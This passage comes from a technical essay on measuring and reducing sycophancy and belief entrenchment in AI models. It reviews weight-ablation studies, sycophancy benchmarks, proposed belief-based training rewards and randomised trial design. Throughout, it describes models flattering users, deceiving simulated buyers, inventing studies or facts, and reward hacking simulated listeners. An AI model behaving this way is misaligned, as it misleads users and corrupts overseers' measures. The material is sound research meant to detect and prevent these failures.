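Some researchers try to find the parts of a model that produce sycophancy and alter only those. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) corrected selected neurons in two Gemma models using very little training data. On the larger model, a method that tuned a different part of the network did better than this correction on several tests, including one of how readily the model accepts delusional statements. The same method did worse on the smaller model.

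Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. For each of two open models, they collected 512 examples in which it gave in to a user. They estimated how much less likely the sycophantic reply would become if each weight w were zero:

score = −w × (rate at which the reply's loss changes with w)

They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring to zero, which is about one in ten million of the model's weights.

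The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under different forms of pressure, and did about as well as before on standard tests of reading, knowledge and coding. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these sources would have corrected a mistake. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved such sources.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 per cent were the same, so the two behaviours seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights. A different method might therefore reduce one behaviour without the other, although removing these weights didn't.

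Researchers found no consistent evidence that sycophancy about facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with taking the user's side in moral matters. A remedy that reduces sycophancy on multiple-choice questions may therefore not reduce it when someone asks whether they were right to leave a sibling off a guest list.

### What should stay constant

A developer has to decide which parts of a reply may depend on the user before training can enforce the decision. For the parent, a sensible set of rules might be:

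| What the parent adds | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks later starts help | The points the reply responds to | The choice of studies and the verdict |
| She is worried about a vote at her school | Warmth and tone | The choice of studies and the verdict |
| She already knows the sleep research | How much space the reply gives to it | The account of where the evidence points overall |
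| Results rose at a school that changed its hours | The verdict, by as much as one school warrants | The account of the other research |
| She needs the case for later starts for a debate | The reply may argue one side | A clear statement that it is only one side |

The parent who already knows the research is the most difficult case. An assistant that tells people only what they haven't heard will mostly give supporters evidence against their view, since they already know the evidence for it. This evidence is informative, but if the parent treats these studies as a random sample of the research, she will lower her confidence too far. Also telling her the overall balance of the evidence would help her weigh the studies correctly.

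A rule against false statements isn't a substitute for a rule about selection, as Chandra and colleagues' simulations showed.

Letting the tone vary seems reasonable, because validation in Rathje and colleagues' experiment mainly affected people's enjoyment. But it may be difficult to train tone and content separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers should therefore repeat the paired-stance test after adjusting the tone.

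### What sycophancy scores measure

Developers who train a model in one of these ways usually report a lower sycophancy score, but the available tests measure quite different behaviours.

| Test | What counts against the model |
|---|---|
| SycEval | Giving way when a user disputes its answer to a mathematical or medical question |
| ELEPHANT | Validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, or accepting the premise of the question |
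| Syco-Bench | Taking the user's side, mirroring their views, or accepting delusional statements, among other things |
| Psychosis-bench | Confirming a delusion, helping with something harmful, or failing to intervene |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses the first two of these tests to compare models at different stages of training. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which has 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each and uses a language model to grade the replies. A model can improve on one of these tests without improving on another, as the mixed results for corrected neurons show.

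The score may also not apply to the product people use. Most automated tests send prompts directly to a model through its programming interface (API), without the website or app around it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with the chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations, and performance differed considerably between the two interfaces. Developers should repeat their tests in the finished product.

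Even an accurate score measures a model's replies, not users' beliefs, and the two diverged in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The experiments on consistency training and on removing weights measured only the models' answers, so they can't show whether users' beliefs would have changed less.

A model could also have a stance gap of zero and still entrench beliefs. For example, an assistant could offer 8-10-12 to players of the guessing game whatever they guessed. Its stance gap would be zero, but players who guessed "increases by two" would still become more confident in a wrong answer.

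## Training on the effect that replies have on beliefs

A model can pass the paired-stance test and still make users surer than they should be, so a developer might prefer to base the model's reward on how users' beliefs change after talking to it. Researchers have already used rewards of this kind to make a model mislead a simulated listener less, and to make chatbots more persuasive to real people. No published study appears to have used one to reduce entrenchment and then measured people's beliefs, so the first three rewards in this section are proposals.

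### One training step

Training would repeat these steps many thousands of times:

1. Choose a claim and sample a user with a credence in it, such as a parent who gives 0.70 to the claim that later school starts improve exam results.
2. Let the model and the user talk for several turns.
3. Ask the user for her credence again. Suppose it is now 0.85.
4. Calculate the reward from the two credences and anything else the reward requires, such as the correct answer.
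5. Adjust the model so that replies from conversations with above-average rewards become more likely, and replies from the others less likely.

Each conversation produces only one reward, so training needs many conversations to separate the replies that affected the reward from those that didn't. People can't provide that many, so the user would have to be simulated.

### Accuracy gain

The simplest reward is how much closer the user moved to the truth:

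accuracy gain = (prior − truth)² − (posterior − truth)²

The truth is either 1 or 0, so this is the fall in the user's Brier score. The reward for the parent's move from 0.70 to 0.85 is 0.07 if later starts do help and −0.23 if they don't.

Flattery can earn a reward by luck in one conversation, but its average reward over many claims is negative if users are well calibrated. Suppose that 70 per cent of the claims users hold at 0.70 are true, and the model raises their confidence to 0.85 whether or not the claim is true. The reward is 0.0675 for each true claim and −0.2325 for each false one, so the average is 0.7 × 0.0675 − 0.3 × 0.2325 = −0.0225. This is minus the square of the unwarranted shift (0.15²).

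The squares in the formula are essential because without them it would reward flattery. If the reward were the reduction in unsquared distance from the truth, the same flattery would gain 0.15 on 70 per cent of claims and lose 0.15 on the rest, an average gain of 0.06. The model would get an even higher reward by making everyone certain.

Even when the reward is based on squared error, a model can increase its reward by flattering users who are too cautious. If 80 per cent of the claims that users hold at 0.60 are true, a model that raises every credence to 0.80 gets an average reward of 0.04 per conversation without helping users tell which claims are true. Developers can prevent this by training on claims that are true as often as users' credences imply.

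This reward only works for claims with known answers. Forecasting questions are a good source of such claims, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended.

### A slope penalty

A developer can use the entrenchment slope for questions without known answers:

reward = −(b1)²

Here b1 is the slope across a batch of users. He et al. suggest using their slope as a training objective, though for models' reasoning rather than users' beliefs. They also sensibly propose testing whether training on the slope improves Brier scores on questions with known answers.

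The slope belongs to a whole batch, so the developer has to work out how much each conversation contributed:

b1 = sum of (prior − average prior) × change / sum of (prior − average prior)²

When the slope is positive, a conversation that moves a user towards the batch's average prior reduces the slope. The penalty therefore trains the model to move users towards that average, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

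Noise is also a problem. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 0.22, as in the Puppet conversations, and priors have a standard deviation of 0.20, the slope estimated from a batch of 64 users has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than a true slope of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 3,000 users per batch.

If the penalty is the square of the estimated slope, its expected value is the square of the true slope plus the variance of the estimate. The model can lower that variance, and so its penalty, by doing anything that makes users' beliefs change less, including giving them less information. A developer could avoid this by splitting each batch in half at random, estimating the slope separately in each half, and using the product of the two estimates as the penalty. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average the product equals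 the square of the true slope.

### A reference match

The third reward compares the user's final credence with the one she would have reached after seeing a balanced set of evidence:

reward = −(posterior − reference)²

Suppose a parent initially puts the probability of a benefit at 0.60, and the research consists of five equally good studies, two that found a benefit and three that found none. Each study has a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of its own finding. Together they divide her odds by 4, which gives a reference of 0.27. A reply that describes all five should bring her to 0.27 and receive the maximum reward of 0. A reply that mentions only the two favourable studies brings her to 0.96 and receives −0.47.

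If later starts do help, the accuracy gain would favour the model that left out three studies, but the reference match would not, because it depends on what the evidence warrants. The reference match is therefore the closest of the three to the definition of entrenchment. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) similarly compares a reward based on a game's true hidden state with one based on the evidence, for AI agents that state their own beliefs during the game.

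The reference credence is easy to obtain in the guessing game, because random sequences that obey the true rule are balanced evidence, and Batista and Griffiths' equations give the credence that a rational player should reach after seeing them. It is harder to obtain for school start times, because somebody has to decide which studies to include and how strong each one is, and the model will learn any bias in those decisions. One can also show the balanced evidence to a second copy of the simulated user, who never talks to the model, and use that copy's final credence as the reference.

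| Reward | Data needed besides the user's two credences | Usable without known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | The correct answer to each claim | No |
| Slope penalty | A large batch of users with varied priors | Yes |
| Reference match | A balanced set of evidence and a way to turn it into a credence | Yes |

### Earning the reward without helping anyone

A model that gives empty replies doesn't change users' beliefs, so its slope is zero and it gets the best possible score on the slope penalty. It also gets a perfect reference match whenever the balanced evidence favours neither side. Its accuracy gain is 0, which is better than the flatterer's −0.0225 but worse than that of a model that makes users' beliefs more accurate. Developers who use the slope penalty therefore also need to reward the model for informative replies.

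The slope can also be zero because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model moves half of the users who start at 0.70 up to 0.85 and the other half down to 0.55. It also moves half of the users who start at 0.30 down to 0.15 and the other half up to 0.45. The average change is zero at both starting points, so the slope is zero, although half of the users are more entrenched. A model could do this by flattering people about politics and contradicting them about health. Calculating a slope for each topic would reveal that pattern, but each estimate would come from fewer users and be noisier. The accuracy gain would penalise both kinds of error if users' starting beliefs were well calibrated.

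The accuracy gain has the opposite weakness, because it rewards any method of moving people towards the truth. If later starts help, an honest summary that takes the parent from 0.70 to 0.85 earns 0.07, while an invented study that takes her to 0.99 earns 0.09. If the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation had the correct answer, an accuracy reward would train it to give whichever report most raised the user's confidence in the truth. In 16 per cent of rounds, both of its facts support the wrong answer, and it would earn the most by inventing a fact.

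Outside training, the model often won't know the answer. If its own credence in a claim is m, and m is well calibrated, its expected accuracy gain is

(prior − m)² − (posterior − m)²

which is highest when the user ends up at m. The reward therefore teaches the model to bring everyone round to its own view. This helps users when the model is better informed than they are. When it is confidently wrong, a model trained in this way will be good at convincing people of its mistake.

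A model can also match a reference by the wrong means. It could simply tell the parent that 27 per cent is the right figure, or flatter her and then invent an objection just strong enough to bring her to that figure. Her credence would then be warranted, but she would hold it for bad reasons and might abandon it in her next conversation. All three rewards therefore need a separate check on whether the replies are true and representative.

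### Exploiting a simulated user

Training rewards replies that change the simulated user's beliefs, including replies that wouldn't change a person's. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with human and simulated users, and scored how sycophantic the user and the model were in each. Human users became only slightly more sycophantic towards the model over a conversation. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to respond to, and grew more so as the conversation went on.

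If a simulated parent accepts whatever the assistant tells her, stating the answer will change her beliefs as much as explaining it. Training would then not favour explanations, but a real parent might ignore an answer without one.

With human users, sycophancy on each side predicted more from the other in the next turn, whereas with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Mutual escalation is one of the main things a developer would want to train away, but it may rarely occur in simulated conversations, which would give the model little opportunity to learn to avoid it.

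Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's replies become less likely under the original model. This limits how much the model can exploit a simulator's weaknesses, but also how much it can improve. Developers can also train with several simulators and test on one that they left out of training.

### Models trained on simulated listeners

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, came closest to the training step described above. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, played a seller who wanted a buyer to visit a house. Another language model played the buyer, and the researchers tracked the buyer's beliefs about the features of the house. Training penalised the seller for

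(buyer's distance from the truth after − distance before) / number of seller's messages

This measure of how far the seller had misled the buyer, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model and 0.11 after training. The seller's success at its task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the paper describes this as no significant sacrifice. Some loss is expected, since an honest seller of a poor house should attract fewer visitors. But supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced the measure to 0.25 with almost no loss of success, and might be the better choice for some purposes.

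The formula uses plain distance, which would encourage overconfidence if the seller had to guess. But the seller knew the facts about the house, so making the buyer certain of them was the right goal. The formula also divides by the number of messages, which is a more serious flaw because a seller could halve its penalty by spreading the same deception over twice as many messages.

Twenty people rated 60 of the untrained models' dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the belief measure (0.79) than with any of the four alternative measures. This suggests that the belief measure captures what people mean by deception, but nobody measured the beliefs of people who had talked to the trained seller. The buyer also had no strong view of the house at the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training reduces entrenchment.

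Two earlier studies did test their trained models on people. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to sound confident only when they were right. A simulated listener accepted or rejected each answer to a trivia question based on how confident the answer sounded. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated accepted wrong answers as worse than rejected right ones. Human listeners then accepted 47 per cent fewer wrong answers from the trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones.

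The researchers told the simulated listener to ignore its prior knowledge, but it kept using it. They solved this by deleting the answer from the text before giving it to the listener. A developer who simulates a parent with mistaken beliefs will probably face the same problem, since the language model playing her may use more knowledge of the research than she is supposed to have.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a model for the forecasts that readers could make from its text. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader used it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The reward was essentially

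log(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

Like the Brier score, this score is best on average when the reader's probabilities match how often each answer is right. After training, Llama 2 7B included phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" in its paragraphs. Human readers' forecasts were better calibrated with these paragraphs than with those from a model trained only to be factual, and they were at least as accurate.

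Band and colleagues also took precautions to keep the model from exploiting the simulated reader. They penalised departures from the original model and added a constant to the reward because this reduced reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways). An inexpensive simulated reader provided the rewards, but they used a different simulated reader to choose the final version from the five with the highest rewards.

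These two studies show that training on a simulated reader's beliefs can improve real readers' judgements. But the people in both were supposed to judge the answers without relying on their own knowledge, so the studies don't show whether this training reduces entrenchment, which requires a prior opinion. Reading one paragraph about a trivia question is also much simpler than having a long conversation about something the user cares about.

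### A reward learned from people

Developers could learn the reward from people instead of simulated users. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this to make chatbots more persuasive. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a chatbot tried to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations, on 707 issues, to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would shift someone's rating. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

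New participants talked to the resulting chatbots. Choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points with two Llama models, but by an average of only 0.6 points with models that large companies had already trained extensively. The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this did not significantly increase persuasion.

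This shows that people's recorded changes in belief can guide a chatbot and that the effect carries over to new people. But the chatbots argued for a position chosen in advance, so they were rewarded for moving users towards it, whether or not it was true or users already leaned that way.

Choosing persuasive replies also reduced the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.2 points, although accuracy was not part of the reward. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, and across the whole study the methods that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive and less accurate. But telling a Llama model to make up information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness. False claims may therefore be a by-product of including more information and not a cause of the persuasion. If so, a developer could penalise false claims without giving up much of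 the belief-based reward.

The same method could serve the opposite purpose. Researchers would collect conversations about claims with known answers, train a model to predict each reply's accuracy gain, and have the assistant send the reply with the highest predicted gain. The original model would still write every reply, which limits how strange the results could become. Many of the conversations would have to involve users who start out wrong, since a model trained mostly on users who are right could learn that agreement improves accuracy.

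### Training models to seek the truth

Another approach is to train a model to reason better, in the hope that its users will benefit. Qiu describes several experiments of this kind in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a blog post about research in Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme. The post lists seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including confirmation bias, repeating common wisdom, and avoiding conclusions that might offend, and proposes measures for six of them.

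One of the seven is latent sycophancy. The post defines sycophancy as replies that systematically make people more confident in what they already believe. Sycophancy is latent when it enters the model's reasoning before the reply, where it can change the model's conclusion. Qiu tested for this with questions that had two answers, a true one and a false one that was easier to justify. The user supported the false answer without giving a reason. The models became less accurate, and their written reasoning was less likely to mention considerations that favoured the true answer but were harder to think of.

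An assistant could plausibly leave out counterarguments this way without intending to flatter. If the parent's opinion stops the model from thinking of the three unfavourable studies, the model can't mention them. But the test measured only the model's accuracy and reasoning, and the model may have considered points that it didn't write down.

**Rewarding coverage.** Qiu's first training method was for questions without known answers. It starts from a human-written response, which may be of poor quality, and lists the considerations in it. The reward is

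coverage = considerations that the model mentions / considerations on the list

If a response about school starts contains five considerations and the model mentions four of them, the model scores 0.8. Adding a consideration that isn't among the five or reaching a different conclusion doesn't lower the score, whereas training the model to imitate the response would discourage both. The questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a collection of books, and highly cited research papers published after the model's training data ended.

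The post reports very large improvements, including on other subjects and measures, but gives no figures for them in the text. The trained model reasoned at much greater length and began to organise its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, although the reward did not require this. Qiu's impression was that the model became better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them. The reward also has an obvious loophole, because a model can raise its coverage by listing every point it can think of, good or bad.

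**Rewarding accurate forecasts.** The second method rewarded models according to the Brier scores of their own forecasts of real events. This improved forecasts more than imitation or examples in the prompt did. The models' probabilities became better calibrated and better separated likely events from unlikely ones. Imitation also improved this separation, but it made calibration worse. Rewarding accuracy also made models somewhat less inclined to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

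Qiu got a poor result from training a model first on coverage and then on Brier scores, even though the two methods seem complementary. The first helps a model find considerations, and the second helps it weigh them. The post doesn't establish why the combination did poorly, and recommends choosing one method according to the intended use. A developer who plans to combine an accuracy reward with a reward for balanced evidence should test the combination, even if each reward works by itself.

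Improvements also rarely carried over from one measure to another. When Qiu trained a model on one measure and tested it on a different one, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations transferred significantly, and both used the same kind of question for training and testing. Training for consistent answers to conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion on them, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. These results are hard to reconcile with the post's claim that coverage training led to large improvements on other subjects and measures. Qiu describes the study as a basis for further work, not as conclusive.

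All of these experiments trained and scored models on their answers and reasoning. None of the rewards depended on users' beliefs, and nobody measured whether people became less entrenched after talking to the trained models. A model that forecasts well could still tell the parent only the parts of its reasoning that she wants to hear.

Still, even skills as similar as consistency and accuracy mostly failed to improve together in the transfer results, so a developer using belief-based training can't assume that a model trained to correct users' forecasts will also treat their political opinions fairly. A well-designed system prompt was the only method that Qiu found to work robustly across the different failures. Changing the prompt moved the average Brier score between 0.215 and 0.235, a range about 30 per cent as large as the difference between the best and worst of the tested models, which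 varied roughly a hundredfold in size.

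## Designing a trial that can show a reduction

After training a model to entrench beliefs less, a developer still doesn't know whether it will do so when people talk to it. To find out, they need a randomised trial that measures how much the unmodified model strengthens users' beliefs and how much less, if at all, the trained model does.

### Four groups

Participants rate a claim, spend about ten minutes in one of four ways, and rate it again.

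| Group | Between the two ratings, participants | False conclusion the group prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | Do an unrelated puzzle | There was entrenchment to reduce, when the unmodified model caused none |
| Unmodified model | Discuss the claim with the current assistant | Training deserves the credit for something the assistant already did |
| Unmodified model with an instruction | Discuss the claim with the current assistant, which has the best instruction the developer could write | The developer needed training, when a few sentences in the system prompt would have done |
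| Trained model | Discuss the claim with the trained assistant | People's beliefs change less because the replies, or the results with simulated users, improved |

Developers are most likely to neglect the instruction group. If they spend months on training and five minutes on the instruction, training will look better than it is. They should test many instructions on the training topics and use the best one in the trial. One of those tested should tell the assistant to reword the user's statement as a question before answering.

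The trained model has to start from the same version of the assistant that the other groups use, or the trial will mix the effect of training with the effect of an upgrade. All four groups should also run at the same time, because news of a large study of school start times, for example, could otherwise change the beliefs of only the later groups.

### The main result

The main result is the reduction:

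reduction = average signed shift with the unmodified model − average signed shift with the trained model

The developer should report it beside the baseline effect, which here is the unmodified model's average signed shift minus the no-chat group's. Suppose the trial gives these (invented) results in points:

| Group | Average signed shift |
|---|---|
| No chat | −1.0 |
| Unmodified model | +4.0 |
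| Unmodified model with an instruction | +3.0 |
| Trained model | +1.5 |

The baseline effect is 5 points and the reduction is 2.5, so training halved the entrenchment. The no-chat figure is slightly negative because of regression to the mean, which affects every group. The instruction reduced entrenchment by 1 point with almost no effort from the developer, so training adds 1.5 points to that reduction.

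The trial needs a no-chat group to measure the baseline effect, even though the formula for the reduction doesn't use that group. If the baseline effect were zero, the same 2.5-point difference would mean that the trained model weakens beliefs. A claim of reduced entrenchment therefore needs both the baseline effect and the reduction to be clearly above zero.

### Comparing the two models directly

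Finding a significant effect for the unmodified model but not for the trained model, each compared with no chat, doesn't show that training worked. Suppose each group has 250 people and the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives each comparison a standard error of 1.8 points. If the unmodified model's effect is 5 points and the trained model's is 2.5, only the first is significant. But the difference between the two models is also 2.5 points, with the same standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

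In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) describe a closely related mistake in a trial of an anti-ageing cream. Wrinkles improved significantly from baseline in the cream group (P = 0.013) but not in the placebo group (P = 0.11). The media reported improvements of 43 and 22 per cent, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

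To see how often this method misleads, Bland and Altman simulated 10,000 trials of two identical treatments, in which both groups tended to improve. In 37 per cent of the trials, exactly one group improved significantly. Comparing the groups directly gave a false positive in only 4.6 per cent. The error rate of the separate tests depends on their power, P, which is the chance that each one detects its group's improvement. With two groups it is

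2 × P × (1 − P)

which reaches 50 per cent when P is one half. With three groups it can reach 75 per cent.

Comparing each model separately with the same no-chat group misleads less often, because an unusual result in that group affects both comparisons. But suppose training had no effect, and each model has a 50 per cent chance of differing significantly from no chat. In about one trial in six, the unmodified model's effect will be significant and the trained model's won't, so training will wrongly appear to have reduced entrenchment. Comparing the two models directly avoids this problem. Bland and Altman recommend adjusting that comparison for the first measurement, which also makes it more precise.

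### When a percentage is unstable

A headline will probably give the reduction ratio, which is the reduction divided by the baseline effect. In the invented results, it is 2.5/5, or 50 per cent. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 18 to 82 per cent. With 250 in each group, it would run from −35 to 135 per cent, so the data would be compatible with training that made entrenchment worse.

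The ratio of the reduction to the baseline effect becomes meaningless when the baseline is near zero. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 people per group, the estimated baseline effect is 1 point, with a standard error of 0.9, and the reduction is also 1 point, so the ratio is 100 per cent. If chance had made the baseline estimate 0.2 instead, the same reduction would give a ratio of 500 per cent, and a baseline estimate of −0.5 would give −200 per cent.

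The intervals above come from Fieller's method, which allows for error in both parts of a ratio. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to the method, shows that its limits become infinite when the denominator isn't significantly different from zero. Many researchers avoid the method because such results look strange, but *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that can't produce infinite limits may miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. A finite interval around "100 per cent less entrenchment" is therefore not reassuring if the baseline was barely detectable.

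A ratio is reasonable when its denominator is large and well measured. In *Just the Facts*, a full dialogue lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. A single message had an estimated 79 per cent of that effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 per cent. Even then, the developer should report the reduction in points first, because halving a 10-point effect helps users more than halving a 1-point effect.

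### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With a standard deviation of 20 points:

| What the trial should show | Difference in points | People per group |
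|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model entrenches beliefs | 5 | About 250 |
| Training halved the effect | 2.5 | About 1,000 |
| Training beats the instruction, as in the invented results | 1.5 | About 2,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A developer who finds a baseline effect with 250 people per group and reuses that sample size for the trained model will probably fail to detect a real halving of the effect.

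Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points is slightly optimistic. The standard deviation was 22.7 points for the default model in Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, and the results of *Just the Facts* imply about 21 for the main dialogue in its first experiment. If it is 22 points, a trial needs about 1,200 people per group to show that the effect has been halved.

*Just the Facts* also shows that a trial can be less sensitive than planned. Its researchers calculated that 150 people in each altered version of the dialogue and 350 in the original would be enough to detect a halving of the effect. The groups ended up slightly smaller, and each comparison could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 6 to 7 points, or 53 to 63 per cent of the original effect. That effect was about 11 points, more than twice the effect in the invented results.

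Questions about subgroups require far more participants. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest effect of interest, and warns that researchers often plan for the main effect and then report smaller ones. In its example, an interaction with half the size of the main effect and twice the standard error takes 16 times as many people to detect. Suppose the developer wants to know whether training helps men and women differently, and the difference between their reductions is half the overall reduction. If half the participants are women, the standard error of that difference is twice that of the overall reduction, so the trial would need about 16,000 people per group.

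### Fixing the plan before recruiting

The trial should use held-out topics, meaning topics that were not used to train the model, write the instruction or choose between versions of the model. Otherwise, the model may have learned which studies of school start times to mention without learning to choose evidence fairly. The safest approach is to list the topics before training starts and set half aside at random, keeping closely related topics together. For example, if school start times are in the training half, the length of the school day should be too.

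The developer should then stop changing both models and the instruction, and preregister the trial, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should state:

- the formulas for the reduction and the baseline effect
- the held-out topics and the exact wording of the claims
- how many people will take part and when recruitment will stop
- which participants the analysis will exclude
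- how it will treat missing ratings
- the margins for equivalence and for a loss of helpfulness

The stopping point should be fixed in advance because testing the results early adds chances of a false positive. A developer who tests the data halfway through and stops if the result is significant raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. Statistical methods can correct for planned early tests, but the trial plan has to include them.

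Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. Batista and Griffiths planned to exclude people with incomplete answers, but completion rates differed between their groups, so they used a language model to recover partial answers instead. They also replaced the model that coded players' guesses with a cheaper one. They disclosed both changes, and because the original plan was public, readers can judge whether the changes matter.

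### Recording beliefs before assigning groups

The software should save each participant's first rating before assigning them to a group. If people know they are about to talk to a chatbot, they may rate more cautiously than people who expect a puzzle, and the groups would then differ before the conversation starts. For each task, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated their leaning before they were randomly assigned.

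Recording the belief first also lets the software balance the groups. Kim and colleagues randomised people in blocks based on their political party and trust in AI. A trial of entrenchment should use blocks based on the topic and the side people favour, so that all four groups have a similar mix of supporters and sceptics of later school starts. People who answer exactly 50 have no leaning to strengthen, and the software can exclude them before assigning groups without biasing the comparison.

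### Hiding the model and the aim

Participants shouldn't know which model they are talking to. A parent who knows that her assistant was trained not to flatter may trust it more, or look for signs of disagreement. All three chat groups should therefore see the same name, layout and suggested opening message, and wait about as long for replies. Participants will still see how the assistant behaves, but the trial is meant to test the effect of that behaviour.

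The software used in the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. Doing the same in this trial would make it harder for participants to bring in another assistant's answers. But someone in the no-chat group could still consult a chatbot on her phone, so the final questionnaire should include a question about whether participants looked anything up.

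Researchers should also disguise the trial's aim. Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may give the expected answer, which psychologists call a demand effect. If they think the study is about open-mindedness, for example, they may move their second rating towards the middle. This cancels out of the reduction if it happens equally in all the chat groups, but it still affects the baseline effect, because people who did a puzzle have less reason to guess the aim. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that demand effects are a bigger worry when one group chats and another only fills in a survey.

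One solution is to tell everyone that the study involves questions, a puzzle and a chat with an AI, in varying order. The no-chat group then has its chat after the second rating, and the other groups do the puzzle at the end. The claim about school start times should appear among a dozen unrelated ones. Afterwards, participants say what they thought the study was about, and the researchers explain its real purpose.

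The evidence on how much such knowledge matters is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite research in which revealing an experiment's purpose left its effects largely unchanged, and paying people to give the expected answer didn't consistently change their responses. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* found no clear drop in persuasion when people knew the chatbot would try to change their minds, though its results are compatible with a drop of up to 6 points. Disguising the trial's aim is worth doing because it takes little effort.

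### Analysing everyone who was assigned

Some participants in the trained group will type one word and wait for the time to run out, so they will barely use the trained model. The main analysis should still include them, and everyone else, in the group to which the software assigned them. The no-chat group has similarly unmotivated members whom the researchers can't identify, so removing such people only from the chat groups would make the groups different.

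The same applies to people who didn't notice what the chatbot was doing. When Kim and colleagues analyzed only the 1,456 of their 1,983 participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance on the issue, most effects became larger, and one disappeared. This is useful as an additional analysis, but attentive readers may also differ in how readily they change their minds, so it no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

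People who leave before the second rating are a harder problem. More people may well leave when talking to the trained model, because people often dislike disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction was 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed than when it agreed. Asking for the second rating on a page outside the chat would let people quit the conversation early and still complete the study.

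Researchers often assume that people who still leave didn't change their belief. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1 per cent of people left the full dialogue, compared with 0.8 per cent for the single message and 2.4 per cent for the unrelated chat. Counting everyone who left as unchanged barely altered the results. This assumption was cautious because it made the dialogue's effect smaller, and the researchers wanted to show that the dialogue had an effect.

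In a trial of reduced entrenchment, counting people who drop out as unchanged can favour the trained model. Suppose both models strengthen everyone's belief by 5 points, but 2 per cent of people drop out of the unmodified model's group and 10 per cent drop out of the trained model's group. The average increases would be calculated as 4.9 and 4.5 points, so the trained model would appear to entrench less.

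A better approach is to calculate how far the missing people would have to have shifted to overturn the result. Suppose nobody drops out of the group using the unmodified model, and their average shift is +5 points. In the group using the trained model, 10 per cent drop out and the rest shift by an average of +2.5. The dropouts would have to have moved an average of 27.5 points towards their leanings to bring the trained group's true average up to +5. Such a large shift is very unlikely, so dropout is very unlikely to explain the reduction. A reduction of half a point would be much less secure, since an average shift of about 10 points among the dropouts would erase it.

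### Several topics per person

Asking each person about several topics makes the trial cheaper. If a participant discusses k topics, and r is the correlation between her shifts on any two of them, the number of people needed falls to

people for one topic each × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If each person rates four topics and the correlation between their ratings is 0.2, the trial needs 40 per cent as many people as it would with one topic, so 400 people per group can replace 1,000. The analysis has to treat each person's ratings as related, because counting the 1,600 ratings in each group as coming from 1,600 different people would make the standard error about a fifth too small.

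The trial needs enough topics as well as enough people. Suppose the reduction varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five topics, this variation adds a standard error of 0.9 points to the estimate of the average reduction, as much as the random error from having 1,000 people per group. Recruiting more people wouldn't lower this error, but using twenty topics would reduce it to 0.45 points. The trial should therefore draw each participant's four topics from a pool of at least twenty.

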